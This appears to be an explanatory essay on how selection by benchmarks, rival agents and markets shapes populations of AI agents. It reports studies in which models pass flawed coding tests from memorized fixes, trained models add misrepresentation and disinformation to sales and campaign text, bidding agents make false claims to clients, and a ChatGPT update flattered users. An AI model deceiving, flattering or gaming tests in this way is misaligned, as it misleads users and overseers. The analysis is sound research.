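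OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems, which the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 had flaws in the tests or descriptions that could make a correct solution fail. This percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit concentrated on problems that models found hard, but these 82 flawed problems alone make up 16 percent of the full set.

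The most common fault, found in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was tests that were too narrow. In one problem, the task was to write a tool to read type hints in Python code. The hidden tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too broad and checked for things that weren't in the description. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three because the original programmers had fixed all three at once.

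Some models passed such tests anyway because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce a human-written fix or exact details of a problem for at least some tasks.

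A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for selection. Suppose two agents each solve 376 of the 418 problems that the audit did not find faulty. One follows the descriptions, fails all 82 faulty problems, and scores 75.2 percent. The other knows the original software, passes 31 of the faulty problems, and scores 81.4 percent. An operator who copied the higher scorer would be selecting for memory of the software. The 6.2-point gap is slightly larger than the improvement in the best published score over the six months before the audit, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. To match the second agent, the first would have to solve 407 of the 418 sound problems.

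Narrow tests would favour agents that guess which names the original programmers chose, which they could do by remembering the software or by closely imitating its style. Imitating the style might even be useful. Wide tests would favour agents that change more than the description asks for. The extra changes sometimes earn a pass on the benchmark, but a customer who wanted one fault fixed might not welcome changes to other parts of the program.

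The effect depends on what varies in the population. If an operator selects among models, those with more of the benchmark in their training data have an advantage. In each run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, all agents used the same frozen model, so they had access to the same memorized material. Selection could still favour instructions that made the model more likely to use that material, such as a reminder to consider later versions of the software. But the evolved agent also improved on Polyglot, so faulty tests and memorized answers are unlikely to explain most of its gain.

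OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and milder signs of memorized answers there. According to *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, on the news site NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks, some of which again had overly strict tests. If the report is accurate, an agent bred on those tasks could still gain more from guessing what the tests require than from writing better code.

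## Selection by other agents

When agents compete or trade with one another, an agent's success depends on which others it meets. Selection is then frequency-dependent, meaning a variant's fitness changes with how common it and the other variants are. By contrast, an agent's score on a fixed test does not depend on the rest of the population.

### From payoffs to shares

The textbook example is the hawk-dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith analysed with George Price, the author of the Price equation. In a version for software, two agents want the same hour of processor time. Two doves split it. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, but two hawks keep interrupting each other's jobs, and both do worse than a dove that gives way. Suppose the agent on the left leaves these numbers of copies:

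| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 6 |
| Dove | 2 | 4 |

If 10 percent of the agents are hawks and they meet at random, a hawk leaves 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 copies on average and a dove leaves 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8. Mean fitness is 3.96, so the replicator update raises the hawks' share to 0.1 × 5.4 / 3.96, or 13.6 percent. Their advantage shrinks as they meet one another more often. They reach 33 percent after five rounds and 47 percent after ten, and their share stops changing at 50 percent, where both types leave 3 copies on average. If hawks start at 90 percent, their share falls to the same level.

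If every agent were a dove, each would leave 4 copies. Selection has lowered average fitness by a quarter from that level, even though the type leaving more copies increased its share in every round. Average fitness fell because each new hawk lowers the fitness of every other agent. If each variant's fitness were fixed, the average would rise as fitter variants spread.

In the prisoner's dilemma, selection favors defectors even though their spread lowers the average payoff. Two agents that cooperate get 3 each, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent therefore does better by defecting, whatever its partner does. If defectors start at 10 percent of the population, they make up 69 percent after five rounds and 99 percent after eight, while the average payoff falls from 2.89 to about 1.02.

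The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* distinguishes this step-by-step method from testing only whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable. Roughly, a strategy is stable if no rare alternative does better once nearly every agent uses it. Defection is stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In the hawk-dove game, neither type is stable on its own, because a rare member of either type does better than the majority.

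Researchers can fill in a payoff table by experiment. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studied games in which each player submits a program that its opponent can read. It measured the average payoff for every pairing of three types of agent built on the model Kimi-K2: one cooperative, one deceptive, and one that maximized its payoff. It then ran the replicator update on the results. In one game, the payoff maximizers tended to take over from most starting mixes. The study calculated the effects of copying rather than having agents copy each other, so this prediction assumes that the payoff for each pairing would stay the same as the population changed.

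### Opponents and cycles

In coevolution, variants are part of the environment that selects other variants, and they may adapt to one another. This does not necessarily make any of them better overall.

Suppose half of a population always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, a quarter plays paper and a quarter plays scissors. An agent leaves 2 copies after a win, 1 after a tie and 0 after a loss. Paper takes the lead in the third round and peaks at 63 percent in the fifth, by which time scissors is spreading at its expense. Scissors peaks at 83 percent in the ninth, and then rock recovers. The average payoff is 1 throughout, so this selection does not benefit the population as a whole. The swings also grow wider. After ten rounds only 1.6 percent play paper, which is less than one agent in a population of fifty, and if paper dies out, no remaining strategy can beat rock.

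A similar problem affects self-play, a training method in which an agent plays against copies of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how an agent that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, and then rock again, because it forgets how to beat its earlier versions. Although the learning happens within one agent, the opponents still determine which changes help it win.

Fictitious self-play prevents such cycles by training an agent against an even mixture of all its past versions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that the agent can waste many games on opponents far weaker than itself. Prioritized fictitious self-play matches the agent more often with opponents that beat it.

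Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which every kind of army is vulnerable to some other kind. They instead built a league of agents with three roles, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Three main agents tried to beat every agent in the league. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The researchers periodically added frozen copies of the agents to the league and reset the exploiters to a version trained on human games.

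An exploiter could be useful even if it lost to most of the league. If the researchers had kept only the agents with the best overall records, they would probably have discarded many such specialists, and the main agents could have forgotten how to beat them.

The AlphaStar league produced almost 900 players in 44 days. The main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left. In a smaller comparison, plain self-play produced a highly rated agent, but it forgot more. The final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. They played under anonymous accounts, so Vinyals and colleagues caution that the results don't measure how AlphaStar would fare against people who could play it repeatedly and look for exploits.

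### Language models and their opponents

More recent work uses language models to write the competitors. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. GPT-4.1 mini edited the programs, and the MAP-Elites algorithm kept a variety of them within each round.

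A program's score depends on which other programs are still running. In a two-program battle, the programs share 2 points, spread evenly over the available time, until one crashes and the survivor collects the rest. If the crash comes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the other program gets 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 human-written programs. As a group, the specialists defeated or tied with 96.3 percent of the human-written programs, but each specialist defeated or tied with only 27.9 percent on average. Selection by one opponent had produced programs that did well against that opponent but typically lost to most others.

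They then ran the process in rounds, each of which evolved a new program to beat earlier champions. Over the rounds, the champions became better against human-written programs that they had not evolved against. When each new program evolved against up to ten earlier champions instead of just the last, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77 percent. Separate runs also converged weakly towards similar behaviour, though not similar code, and this was visible only across many runs.

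The champions never changed after their own round, so adaptation ran in only one direction. Kumar and colleagues suggest a richer version in which many agents adapt at once, which would be closer to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security.

Researchers also use self-play to train language models. *Stratagem* (2026) builds on the SPIRAL method, in which two copies of a model play games that one side wins and the other loses. The rules determine the reward, so nobody has to judge the answers. But the strength of the opposition matters. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), the performance of agents that imitated stronger players rose with those players' strength up to a point, then declined.

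Other methods have one copy of a model set problems for another to solve. According to *SPADE* (2026), one such system, R-Zero, stops improving after a few iterations. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) identifies a more basic difficulty: the problem-setter can earn its highest reward by disadvantaging the solver, for example with problems whose answers the solver has no way to work out. The paper therefore advises against running enough self-play to explore the rules fully. More selection by an opponent would then make the training worse.

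### When helping pays

Partners select one another too. Suppose helping costs an agent c and gives its partner a larger benefit, b. If helpers receive help in a fraction p of their meetings and other agents receive it in a fraction r, a helper earns bp − c on average and a non-helper earns br. Helping spreads if

b(p − r) > c

If an agent gains 3 from being helped and loses 1 by helping, helping can spread only if helpers receive help in over 33 percentage points more of their meetings than non-helpers do. When agents help everyone they meet and meet at random, helpers and non-helpers receive help equally often, so helping can't spread. This was the case with the tidy coding agents that a scheduler assigned at random. Reciprocity, reputation and partner choice can all direct more help to helpers.

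### Reciprocity

A reciprocator helps at the first meeting and then copies its partner's previous action. Suppose each meeting leads to another with probability w. Two reciprocators each earn b − c per meeting for an average of 1/(1 − w) meetings, while a non-helper earns b from a reciprocator once and then nothing. The reciprocators do better if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. With the numbers above, the chance of another meeting has to exceed one in three.

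This condition assumes that reciprocators are already common. A lone reciprocator among non-helpers pays c at every first meeting and receives nothing.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested reciprocity in strategies written by four language models. Each model wrote 25 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma with each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and turned them into code. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the payoffs given earlier. Populations of 12 agents then evolved by a Moran process, which repeatedly copies one agent, with higher earners more likely to be picked, and deletes another at random. Each of the 500 runs per condition continued until only one attitude was left.

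The table gives the percentage of runs that aggressive agents took over when models wrote strategies from the standard prompt. "Errors" means each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping.

| | 4 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, with errors | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
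| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Expected from drift alone | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without errors, aggressive programs usually lost because the cooperative programs retaliated. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative programs always cooperated with one another, earning 3.0 per round, but cooperated in less than 3 percent of rounds against aggressive programs, which therefore earned only about 1.1 per round against them. With these payoffs, cooperative programs earn more than aggressive ones even when most of the population is aggressive.

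Errors weaken reciprocity because one mistaken defection can set off a series of retaliations. If two programs copy each other's last move and both sometimes make mistakes, they eventually spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25. A more forgiving program can end the retaliation sooner, but a defector can exploit its forgiveness.

With errors and an aggressive majority, aggressive agents won most runs. But drift alone would have given them 67 percent, so selection was still slightly against them. They won more often with some other prompts. When the prompt described a real-world situation without game-theory terms, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies won 77 percent of runs in the same condition.

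The attitude labels can be misleading. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and rewrote its own strategies, aggressive takeovers in the balanced, error-free condition rose from 2 to 23 percent. But the rewritten aggressive programs earned 2.4 per round against one another, up from 1.0 before the rewrite, which is possible only if they cooperated much of the time. A takeover by these programs would therefore reduce the population's payoffs far less than a takeover by the originals.

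Reciprocity also makes one agent's behaviour depend on another's. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired several models in a prisoner's dilemma. The larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another, but when any of them played a small model that defected, both players ended up defecting. A developer who tested a larger model only against itself would have overestimated how much it cooperates in a population that includes defectors.

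### Reputation

Agents that never meet twice can't repay each other, but others may reward an agent for helping someone else. This is called indirect reciprocity.

Under image scoring, an agent's score goes up when it helps and down when it refuses, and agents help only those with high enough scores. According to *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), this strategy is stable against agents that never help if qb > c, where q is the probability of knowing a partner's score, b is what the recipient gains, and c is what the helper gives up. If b is twice c, agents need to know the score more than half the time.

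Agents that help everyone do as well as image scorers when there are no non-helpers, so they can spread by drift. If they become common enough, non-helpers can return and exploit them. An image scorer that refuses to help a non-helper also damages its own score. More sophisticated norms avoid this by treating the refusal as justified, but agents then have to know something about the recipient's record as well as the donor's.

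Vallinder and Hughes tested whether such norms would emerge among language-model agents in a donor game. Twelve agents, all running the same model, began with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, the experimenters paired them so that no two agents met twice. One agent in each pair could give the other any part of its resources, and the recipient received twice that amount. Donors saw what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the experiment ran for ten generations.

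There were five runs for each of three models, all of them now old:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous on average, although only three of the five runs succeeded. In those runs, agents gave away between 50 and 54 percent of their resources in the first generation. In the two failures they gave 44 and 47 percent.
- Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little overall improvement. Several runs rose at first and then collapsed.
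- GPT-4o agents ended up with fewer resources over the generations in all five runs, though the change was tiny in absolute terms.

The Claude results suggest that generosity benefits an agent only when enough other agents are generous, but five runs are too few to locate the threshold. Cooperation among Claude agents increased less when donors could see only the recipient's last donation. This fits the claim that donors used information about whether a refusal was justified, but it also fits the simpler explanation that longer records gave donors more information about how generous agents were in general.

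Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend resources to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's resources. This option somewhat helped the Claude agents, who punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. The Gemini agents punished in 14 percent and became much poorer.

Selection may not have caused the differences between models. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Claude may have raised the donation every time it rewrote a strategy, a mutation bias that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they did not rule out. Selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run and two of the GPT-4o run, but the effect looked weak.

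To separate the two causes, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), which uses a different setting, includes a neutral condition without selection. Its agents don't know the rules of their market, whereas the donor-game agents knew that the best-performing half would survive and could plan for it.

Reputation depends on how information spreads. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents share public gossip and no pair meets twice, so self-interested agents have a reason to give only if others are likely to hear about it and reward them. In the model from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), each agent keeps its own opinion of every other, and donors sometimes fail to help when they intend to. Two observers can therefore disagree about the same agent. If one observer refuses to help that agent, the other may see the refusal as unprovoked and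 think worse of the refuser. Reputation also fails if agents can spread false reports or escape a bad record by changing their names.

### Imitation in large groups

An agent can also spread because other agents' owners copy it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each choose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and tell it to be either selfish or collective. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies per attitude and translated them into code. Each user's agent then played one of the strategies written for that user's choice of model and attitude.

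Agents played three games, each with 20 rounds. In the public goods game, agents chose whether to contribute to a fund that doubled in value and was split equally. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the common pool game, agents harvested a resource that regrew but could run out if too many took too much. Agents could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones. They couldn't communicate or choose their group.

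After four games, each user i looked at another user j, picked at random, and copied j's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i)))

Here π is a user's total payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly payoffs affect imitation. With β = 1, the setting for the main results, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time. If the peer's payoff is 0.1 higher, the probability is 52.5 percent, and if it is 0.1 lower, 47.5 percent. Imitation is therefore only slightly biased toward higher payoffs in any one generation, but the simulations ran for 2,000 generations. In each generation, the model and the attitude also each had a 0.25 percent chance of changing at random.

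The next table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0 for the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100 for the highest.

| Game | Group size | Most common choices | Collective users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini selfish 27%, Claude selfish 24% | 40% | 65 |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT selfish 65% | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 4 | GPT selfish 38%, Claude selfish 31% | 18% | 57 |
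| Collective risk | 64 | GPT selfish 80% | 9% | 23 |
| Common pool | 4 | Gemini collective 43%, Gemini selfish 41% | 56% | 91 |
| Common pool | 64 | Claude selfish 38%, GPT selfish 29% | 19% | 15 |

In groups of 64, users moved towards selfish agents in every game, and welfare was low. As in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody wanted this outcome, but each user copied those who did better while the population as a whole did worse and worse.

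Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some consisted entirely of collective agents, which prospered together and attracted imitators. If half the users are collective, a collective agent has a one in eight chance of being in such a group of four. In a group of 64, the chance is practically zero. Group size also changes the payoffs of the public goods game. An agent that contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 of it in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss from contributing is almost twice as large.

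The common pool result for groups of four again shows that an attitude label can be a poor guide to what a strategy does. Gemini's selfish and collective strategies were almost equally common because even the selfish ones left enough of the resource for it to regrow. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies did badly even when all of them were collective.

The outcome also depends on the strength of imitation, β. With β = 4, a user would copy a peer whose payoff is 0.1 higher about 60 percent of the time. Stronger imitation generally left fewer collective users, although it raised welfare in the small common pool groups by favouring Gemini. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) notes that the size of the stakes can have the same effect as β. Multiplying every payoff by ten strengthens selection when agents imitate according to differences in payoff, but it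 does not change the replicator update, which uses only ratios.

These results seem to conflict with Zúñiga Bolívar's, where cooperation usually won. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the way selection works explains the difference. Another likely reason is that retaliation is more precise in a two-player game, where a program that stops cooperating with a defector hurts only the defector. In an anonymous group of 64, it also hurts 62 others, some of which may then stop cooperating themselves.

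Real users may not behave like the simulated ones, because the simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and assumes that users can see how well others are doing. Willis and colleagues present the results as an indication of where imitation would push a population, but do not predict whether or how quickly it would get there.

### Partner choice

An agent can leave a bad partner and look for a better one instead of retaliating. This avoids harming bystanders, and it can work even when agents know nothing about one another beforehand.

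Suppose again that receiving help adds 3 to an agent's payoff and giving it subtracts 1, that nearly all agents are helpers, and that they leave any partner that fails to help. Two helpers who stay together each gain 2 per round. A non-helper gains 3 from a new partner, which then leaves. If the non-helper finds another helper at once, it gains 3 every round and does better than the helpers, but if each search takes one round, it averages 1.5 and does worse. Partner choice therefore fails to favor helping when partners are too easy to replace. It also fails when they are too hard to replace, because a helper that cannot find another partner may do better by staying with one that helps only occasionally.

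To choose well, an agent needs some way to recognize good work. Coding agents might, for example, each send their finished code to another agent for testing, on a system that starts more copies of the busiest testers. If the coding agents go back to testers that found real faults, they select for careful testing, but if they prefer testers that approve code quickly, careful testers get less work and are copied less. The coding agents and the lenient testers would then benefit from cooperating, but whoever uses the code would be worse off.

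## Selection by buyers and users

Customers can change a population of agents without trying to. If thousands of people cancel their subscriptions to an expensive agent to save money, the vendor may retire it and build its next product from a cheaper one. The traits that made the first agent expensive then become rarer, including any that customers liked.

### How a market selects

The economist Armen Alchian described this kind of process in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that economists can predict what surviving firms will look like without assuming, as they usually did, that firms work out how to maximize their profits. Firms may have little idea what will be profitable, but those that lose money close and those that make money survive. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations.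 Soon the only travellers still driving are those who happened to pick that road.

In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes a positive profit, even if it could have made a larger one. Truncation selection, by contrast, discards the lower-ranked agents however good they are. If ten agents all cover their costs, all ten can stay in the market, at least until a cheaper rival takes their customers. A firm may also profit by chance, and others may copy it anyway.

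In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave firms' routines the role that heredity plays in biology. Routines are settled ways of doing things, such as setting prices or training staff. In their account, profitable firms grow, so their routines govern more of the industry, while unprofitable firms look for new routines or imitate their rivals. A system prompt is a kind of routine that is unusually easy to copy. A company can't exactly reproduce one office's habits in another, but it can run a second agent with exactly the same prompt.

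Selection is slower when customers rarely reconsider their choice. Suppose two agents start with half the customers each, and 60 percent of the customers who reconsider choose agent A. If 5 percent of customers reconsider each month, A's share is 54.6 percent after a year. If half reconsider each month, A's share is almost 60 percent within six months. A doesn't take over in either case, because 40 percent of those who reconsider still prefer B. A market with varied tastes can therefore keep several variants indefinitely.

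Popularity is weak evidence of selection. The blogger bturtel argues in *Darwin's LLMs* that AI models already evolve by natural selection, because developers choose which ones to use, copy and modify. bturtel notes that the most popular models on Hugging Face have millions of downloads and the least popular have none. But if developers tend to pick whatever is already popular, a lucky early lead could grow into a gap that large between equally good models. A link between a model's traits and its number of copies is easier to establish in an experiment.

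### Twenty agents in a simulated market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues ran such an experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). Twenty agents answered arithmetic questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 units per round for submitting any answer, right or wrong. The costs depended on the market:

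- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free.
- In the token market, every token an agent wrote cost 1 unit and wrong answers were free.

An agent left the population when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't have planned a response to the market. A third, neutral condition had no payments. Each round, the program removed two random agents and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

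Under the payment rules, an agent in the accuracy market had to answer 80 percent of questions correctly to break even. The first agents managed 37 percent and lost about 215 units per round. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and the first agents used about 309. At these rates, a typical agent in either market would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left at the end | Final agents from the largest lineage |
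|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 | 32% |

The inherited prompts are in ordinary English, so we can read what evolved. Late prompts in the accuracy market contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Even so, the average agent in the last round of the token market used 160 tokens and would have lost 60 units per round. Selection had probably not finished when the experiment ended.

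Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38 to 67 percent, without any payments. This rise was not significant after a correction for the study's twelve significance tests (p = 0.117), but p was 0.039 before the correction and there were only ten runs, so a real increase can't be ruled out. Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which would be a mutation bias towards longer and more accurate answers. Such a bias could account for around half of the improvement in the accuracy market.

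Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared each market's final round with the neutral one. Accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market and significantly lower in the token market, where token use was also significantly lower. They attribute these three differences to selection. The extra tokens in the accuracy market could be due to mutation bias, since token use there (443) was not significantly different from that in the neutral market (383). The token-market results are especially convincing because selection there moved both traits against any such bias.

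The family trees fit this explanation. Bankruptcies in the token market averaged 1.99 per round, nearly the same as the two removals per round in the neutral condition. Yet in eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Because parents were drawn from only five agents, some lineages would have died out by chance even if profit did not depend on the prompts. But drift would not have moved all ten runs in the same direction, and every token-market run ended with lower accuracy and lower token use than every accuracy-market run.

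### Why cheap agents became inaccurate

The token market neither penalised nor directly favoured wrong answers. Accuracy fell because it was tied to token use. Across all 1,751 prompts, an agent's average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost the same within each condition (0.82 in the accuracy market, 0.81 in the token market and 0.78 in the neutral runs), so selection hadn't created it. It arose because the model was more likely to multiply five-digit numbers correctly when it wrote out the steps.

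This is a correlated response, and its size can be roughly estimated from the correlation. If the selected parents use one standard deviation fewer tokens than average, their accuracy should be about 0.82 standard deviations below average, provided the relationship is roughly linear. With a correlation of 0.2, accuracy would have fallen much less. The relationship can also change. If the agents had had a calculator, they could have been accurate while using few tokens, and the same charge for tokens might not have reduced accuracy.

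A buyer can also counteract a correlated response by paying for the second trait. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both accuracy and tokens, and their averages give an estimate of the fine per error it would need. The final agents in the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often. If both kinds of agent paid 1 unit per token, the accuracy-market agents would be more profitable only if the fine per error exceeded about 337 units. With smaller fines, the token-market agents would be more profitable even though they were wrong nine times out of ten.

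Real markets resemble the token market when buyers pay for answers they can't or don't check. Operators nearly always pay for tokens, but many never learn whether a summary left something out. A buyer who checks some answers and refuses to pay for bad ones in effect imposes a fine.

The study has several limitations, most of which the paper acknowledges. It used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted the rewriting instructions, population size and number of rounds after a pilot. They chose arithmetic knowing that written working improves accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how often such ties occur. The agents didn't trade or communicate, and they didn't compete for customers, because every agent received the same job in every round. The paper compares the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The experiment shows that payment rules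 can be enough to cause selection, but it isn't a model of any actual industry.

### Training a model to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for products, statements for election candidates and posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

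Text feedback helped the models win against their untrained versions in all three tasks, although the gain for Qwen's sales pitches was only half a percentage point. The table gives the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found each of five kinds of harmful content, before and after training with text feedback.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
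| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source article reported at least 78.

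Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Across 1,024 test products, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches to 13. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. Both numbers are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, while text feedback gained 5.9 points and raised it by 14.0 percent.

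The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The increases in misrepresentation and populism therefore look more robust. El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. These people only compared descriptions and didn't buy anything, so a product could not disappoint them.

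This is adaptation by one model, because nobody copied or removed agents according to their sales. The training could still produce a variant that a market then selects. Suppose 10 percent of sellers use the trained model, sellers compete in random pairs, and each seller leaves copies in proportion to its sales. If the trained model wins 56.2 percent of its contests with the untrained one, its share reaches 27 percent after ten rounds and passes half in the nineteenth. Misrepresentation would rise as a correlated response, but only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent even if the trained model replaced the untrained one completely.

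The buyers might also be agents. El and Zou point out that sellers could then train cheaply against simulated customers that closely resemble the real ones. Sales would also depend on how the marketplace ranked and displayed the sellers.

### Bidding for contracts

Deception was much more common in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Two agents bid for a contract, each with a private description of its real abilities, costs and limits. A client, played by GPT-4o, read only their public statements and picked a winner. A second GPT-4o agent, which could see the private descriptions, counted false claims. Six models took turns as bidders for 50 contracts in fields from technology consulting to retail.

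An agent reflected on a bidding session and then rewrote its own instructions once. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10 percent to 20–48 percent after the rewrite. The share of sessions with at least one false claim was already 84–94 percent and rose to 90–98 percent. The share of conversational turns containing deception increased more clearly, from 36–64 percent to 48–78 percent.

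The agents won more often and lied somewhat more, but it is unclear how much the extra lying helped. Agents that have seen a rival's pitch can also improve their own honestly, for example by addressing the client's requirements more directly.

The paper concludes that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the experiment can't establish this because it never included a test of a few honest bidders entering a population of deceptive ones. Each agent changed its own instructions and none was copied, so this too is adaptation by individual agents.

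The experiment also did not include a truly honest rival. Some agents received guidance to win through honesty, and one of these, built on Gemini, won every contract. But the Gemini and Kimi agents with this guidance lied in fewer turns while making more distinct deceptive claims per session, 5.3 to 5.4 compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the greater rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

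Instructions evolved for one contract were also tested on nine others. With instructions to deceive, the Gemini and Qwen agents won all nine. With instructions to be honest, Qwen won six. This is some evidence that deception transfers more easily, but the difference for Qwen is three contracts.

The client in these experiments never sees the finished work, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their arena may not capture long-term reputation. Suppose a deceptive bidder wins 60 percent of its first bids and an honest one wins 40 percent. If 80 percent of either bidder's clients renew after each contract, the deceptive bidder averages 3 contracts per first bid and the honest one 2. If clients can judge the work, the renewal rate might instead be 90 percent for the honest bidder and 50 percent for the deceptive one. The honest bidder would then average 4 contracts per first bid and the deceptive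 one 1.2.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

One case of selection by users' reactions occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to the quirks of the people who judge them instead of improving the answers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

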